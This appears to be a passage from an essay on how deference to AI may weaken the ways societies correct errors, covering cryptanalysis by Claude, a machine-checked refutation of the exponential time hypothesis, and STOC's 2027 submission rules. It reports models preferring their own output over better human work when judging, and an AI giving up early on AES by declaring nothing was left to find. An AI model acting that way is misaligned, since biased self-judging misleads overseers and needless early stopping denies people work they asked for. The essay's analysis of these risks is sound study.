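Once people report what they see, a better adviser's remaining mistakes are therefore only a little harder to correct. But hardly anyone has a selfish reason to check. Some people will check anyway because their work requires it. A surgeon who relies on a wrong description of an artery will find that the artery is somewhere else, but a mistake that never interferes with anyone's work could last much longer.

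Two theories can be tested against each other only if somebody has taken each one seriously enough to work out its predictions. Galileo could use the phases of Venus against Ptolemy because other arrangements of the planets predicted something different. If everyone asks the same AI which theory is right, fewer people will spend years developing the other one. But an AI can also quickly work out the predictions of an unpopular theory for anyone who asks.

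Valla's methods for dating a text would still work on old documents but poorly on an AI's answer, which has no single author and which a different model may word differently next year. A philologist would have to trace the answer to the texts the model learned from, and usually only the company that trained it has those records. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that preserving texts from before AI can keep training data clean but can't restore the independence of people who now consult a model before they write. Two later authors who agree may both be repeating the same model, much as the manuscripts of the Digest repeated the order of one copy.

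Dissent within commentaries needed a close reader and a custom of recording objections. A user can ask an AI for objections to its answer, and may well get more than a medieval student heard. But a Paris master had to present objections whether or not his students wanted them, while a user in a hurry can stop at the answer. Commentary was also a weak means of correction, since Aristotle's account of projectiles survived for two centuries after Buridan refuted it.

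Deference to AI removes a motive for correcting others, but rewards can restore it, and scholars can still make a name by refuting an accepted view. Their refutations may lack an expert audience, however, because AI lets people write papers faster than experts can judge them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years. ICLR, a machine learning conference, found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who was also a reviewer for the conference. It attributes much of the recent growth in submissions across the field to papers that none of their own authors would be qualified to review.

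Galileo could publish in Leiden because the Roman Inquisition had no authority over the printer there. But a scholar whose university defers to one AI gains little by moving to a university that defers to a similar AI. If five advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong on one question in 100,000. If they share all their mistakes, they will all be wrong on one question in ten. Real systems lie somewhere between, and the study of how models edit social media posts suggests that their faults are often biased in the same direction.

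The second column of the next table draws on the historical cases. The other two are inference.

| Means of correction | What it needed | Need most at risk | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the object | Access to the object and a reason to bother | Motive | Survives where practical work exposes the error |
| Test between rival theories | A developed rival and a measurement on which the two differ | Private evidence | Weaker, unless people ask AI to develop rivals |
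| Dating and attributing texts | Other texts of known date | Private evidence | Survives for old texts, weak for AI answers |
| Dissent within commentaries | Close reading and a custom of recording objections | Audience | Survives, but seldom displaces an error |
| Rewards for correcting others | Credit for being first and competent judges | Audience | Survives if judging keeps pace |
| Exit to another institution | Somewhere that does not defer to the same source | Channel | Weaker if institutions use similar models |

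### AI as a finder of errors

AI can also supply the private evidence that people have stopped collecting. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a message or website is genuine. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

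HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if they could find it efficiently, but nobody had determined whether this was possible for HAWK. The model found such a symmetry, which cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, so people outside a field may now be able to find mistakes that its specialists missed.

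No one had the evidence before the model found it, so this error was not entrenched. The case shows that AI can make new evidence easy to get, but not that people who defer to AI would accept evidence that it is wrong.

Expectations can also stop people from looking for an answer. After an OpenAI model refuted a mathematical conjecture, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that belief in the conjecture had probably limited human progress on it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told the magazine that experts and students may spend less time on a problem with a reputation for being hard, which keeps it unsolved.

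An AI that has learned from experts can also pick up their pessimism. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to improve the known attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, its early runs ended with messages that this was the most-studied cipher of its kind and that there was nothing easy to find. Claude was already able to find a better attack, but it needed a person to push it to keep looking. A researcher with no new cryptographic idea sent it a few short messages telling it to keep looking for something original. Within about a week it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its type, on a weakened version of AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling.

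### Machine-checked proof

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which had been a common assumption in computer science since 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis held that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps.

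*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog *Computational Complexity*, gives the new method's running time as 2 raised to a constant times *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), apart from a smaller factor. Because log log *n*/√(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any positive constant *c*.

Nobody could have discovered this by timing a computer. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best version of the method tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, far more than any computer could store. The proof is therefore the only evidence against the hypothesis, whereas the HAWK attack can be run on a key chosen for the purpose.

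OpenAI also released a proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anyone can rerun the checker, so a reader doesn't have to trust OpenAI, its model or a referee's patience. No earlier community had a comparable check, which lets even Hardwig's layperson test part of an expert's work.

The checker can't verify whether the formal statement means what people think it means. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) argues that verifying this becomes the bottleneck as Lean code gets easier to produce, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that in software, a mistake in the specification can be as dangerous as a bug. Szeider read OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it expressed the intended result. Reading the statement this way takes much less work than checking the proof,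 but it requires someone who knows the subject.

*AI4SLT* (2026) describes what can happen when nobody reads the statement carefully. An AI agent was helping to build a Lean library of statistical theory, and three false statements in it survived several rounds of the agent's own review. The agent trusted the statements, much as Mondino's students trusted their text, so it kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever more drastic changes to their structure. It took a person constructing counterexamples to find that the statements themselves were wrong.

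Experts also accept results before they have checked or understood them. Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the refutation himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was dead. Another OpenAI proof had solved an open problem posed by Henry Yuen, who wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization". It was reasonable for both to defer, because other people could expose a false report by running the check.

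The follow-up to the refutation was much more open than Sylvius's defence of Galen. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Anthropic released its own proof. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, joined the team reviewing its refutation, without pay or confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the team plans to produce a proof that people can read in full.

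### Who judges the corrections

These successes came in fields where a computer can run an attack or check a proof. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that even in mathematics, OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it received. The model's failure to find a mistake is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Where no quick check exists, judging a result can take longer than producing it. Claude took a week to develop its attack on the weakened AES, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Anthropic expects human researchers to become the bottleneck in cryptography. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that under this kind of pressure, a person supposed to supervise a machine may approve whatever it recommends.

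Letting AI do the judging as well is an obvious but risky remedy. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. If the system that gives the accepted answer also decides which objections deserve attention, such a preference would count against the people most likely to correct it.

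That conclusion is an inference from Epoch's finding. Epoch tested ordinary tasks such as graphic design and research planning, and did not ask models to assess corrections of their own mistakes. Models also change quickly. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best average score was 65% in October, and a newer model reached about 82% in November. But a higher average score would not necessarily remove the preference, and a judge's bias is harder to challenge when the judge is usually right.

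People could reduce the problem by having one company's model judge another's work, as long as the two models don't share the same faults. An easier precaution is to mix known errors into the material and count how many the judge catches, a test historians can't run on medieval lecturers.

### Philosophy

A proof checker can establish that a philosopher's conclusion follows from the premises but not whether the premises are true, and many important disagreements are about premises. Von Neumann's argument against hidden variables would have passed such a check, because Hermann's objection was to one of its assumptions.

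Philosophers do refute one another, often with examples. Many once thought that knowledge is a true belief held for good reasons. But someone might glance at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. She would have a true belief and a good reason for it, yet most people who consider the case judge that she doesn't know the time. After Edmund Gettier published two examples of this type in 1963, most philosophers gave up the old definition.

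The evidence in such a case is the reader's own judgment about the example. If a thousand readers consider the clock separately and nearly all agree, their agreement is some evidence. If they all ask the same AI and repeat its verdict, there is only one judgment. Routine deference would therefore remove the evidence. In anatomy, anyone who became curious could still examine a body, but a philosopher who has always asked an AI first may have no independent judgment to return to.

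Qiu and colleagues, who proposed the lock-in hypothesis, give slavery as an example of a harmful moral belief that a population might settle on where no objective truth is available to correct it. Many philosophers would reply that there is a moral truth about slavery, but a society would still need some way to notice it. The people harmed by a moral mistake often have the best evidence of it. Enslaved people knew what slavery did to them, but the law in slave societies usually denied them a hearing. Dai Zhen made a similar complaint about the powerful. Giving the people harmed a way to testify may do more to correct a moral error than a better argument would, whether the accepted view comes from a commentary or from an AI.

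Of the six means of correction, philosophy depends most on dissent within commentaries, rewards for criticism and exit to another school, all of which have historically worked slowly. An error shared by the leading AI systems would therefore probably last longer in philosophy than in anatomy or mathematics, though no study has tested this.

AI could also help philosophers. It can produce many counterexamples to a definition, defend a position that nobody in the department holds, and point out that an argument fails, with no career to risk by doing so. A reader who asks it for objections and then judges them is not deferring to it, but there is a danger in asking it to judge the arguments.

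### The STOC rules and their predecessors

Checking a proof is different from understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 working through a difficult manuscript until he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, and he had none.

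The organisers of STOC worry that AI will make this common, because people can now write papers on important problems without understanding them or the area. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out the rules for 2027. Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name and in public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author, who may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves.

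The video requirement resembles the rule of 1252 that made candidates at Paris spend years answering questions in class. The Paris rule was harder to satisfy in one respect, because a respondent had to meet objections as they came. Someone who has rehearsed an AI's explanation can give a good recorded talk, and nobody can interrupt to ask why a step works. A short live conversation would test understanding better, but a committee with 1,665 papers might struggle to arrange it.

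Unlike the Jesuit rule about Aristotle, the STOC policy protects no doctrine, and authors may refute whatever they like. But it may keep out a correct result whose discoverer can't explain it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. The researcher who supervised the HAWK attack was no expert on lattices, and might have given a poor talk about a real flaw. The barbers at the old dissections would have had the same trouble. STOC's organizers would answer that a conference exists partly so that people can learn from speakers. That is fair, but some other venue then has to accept corrections from people who can't give the talk.

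Kretschmer argues in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that journals and conferences should urgently require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. These accounts would let later readers see that ten agreeing papers all relied on the same model. They would serve much the same purpose as the Royal Society's rule about separating observations from conjectures. But people may not comply. Students at Paris stopped taking the oath of 1272, and an author who hides an AI's contribution is hard to catch.

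STOC also tells reviewers to use AI to support their judgment, not replace it, which is close to what Lange recommends. But the policy doesn't require them to form a judgment first. The film experiments, in which wrong AI answers displaced correct ones, suggest that this matters. A reviewer could write down a verdict and confidence level before consulting an AI, as the Mishnah had junior judges speak before senior ones. An editor could then see how often reviewers changed their minds, and in which direction.

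STOC calls all of its rules experiments. There is no evidence yet of whether they work, because STOC will not tell authors its decisions until February 2027. Counting submissions will show whether the limit of five reduces the load. To find out whether the videos detect a lack of understanding, the organisers would have to question some of the authors who passed.
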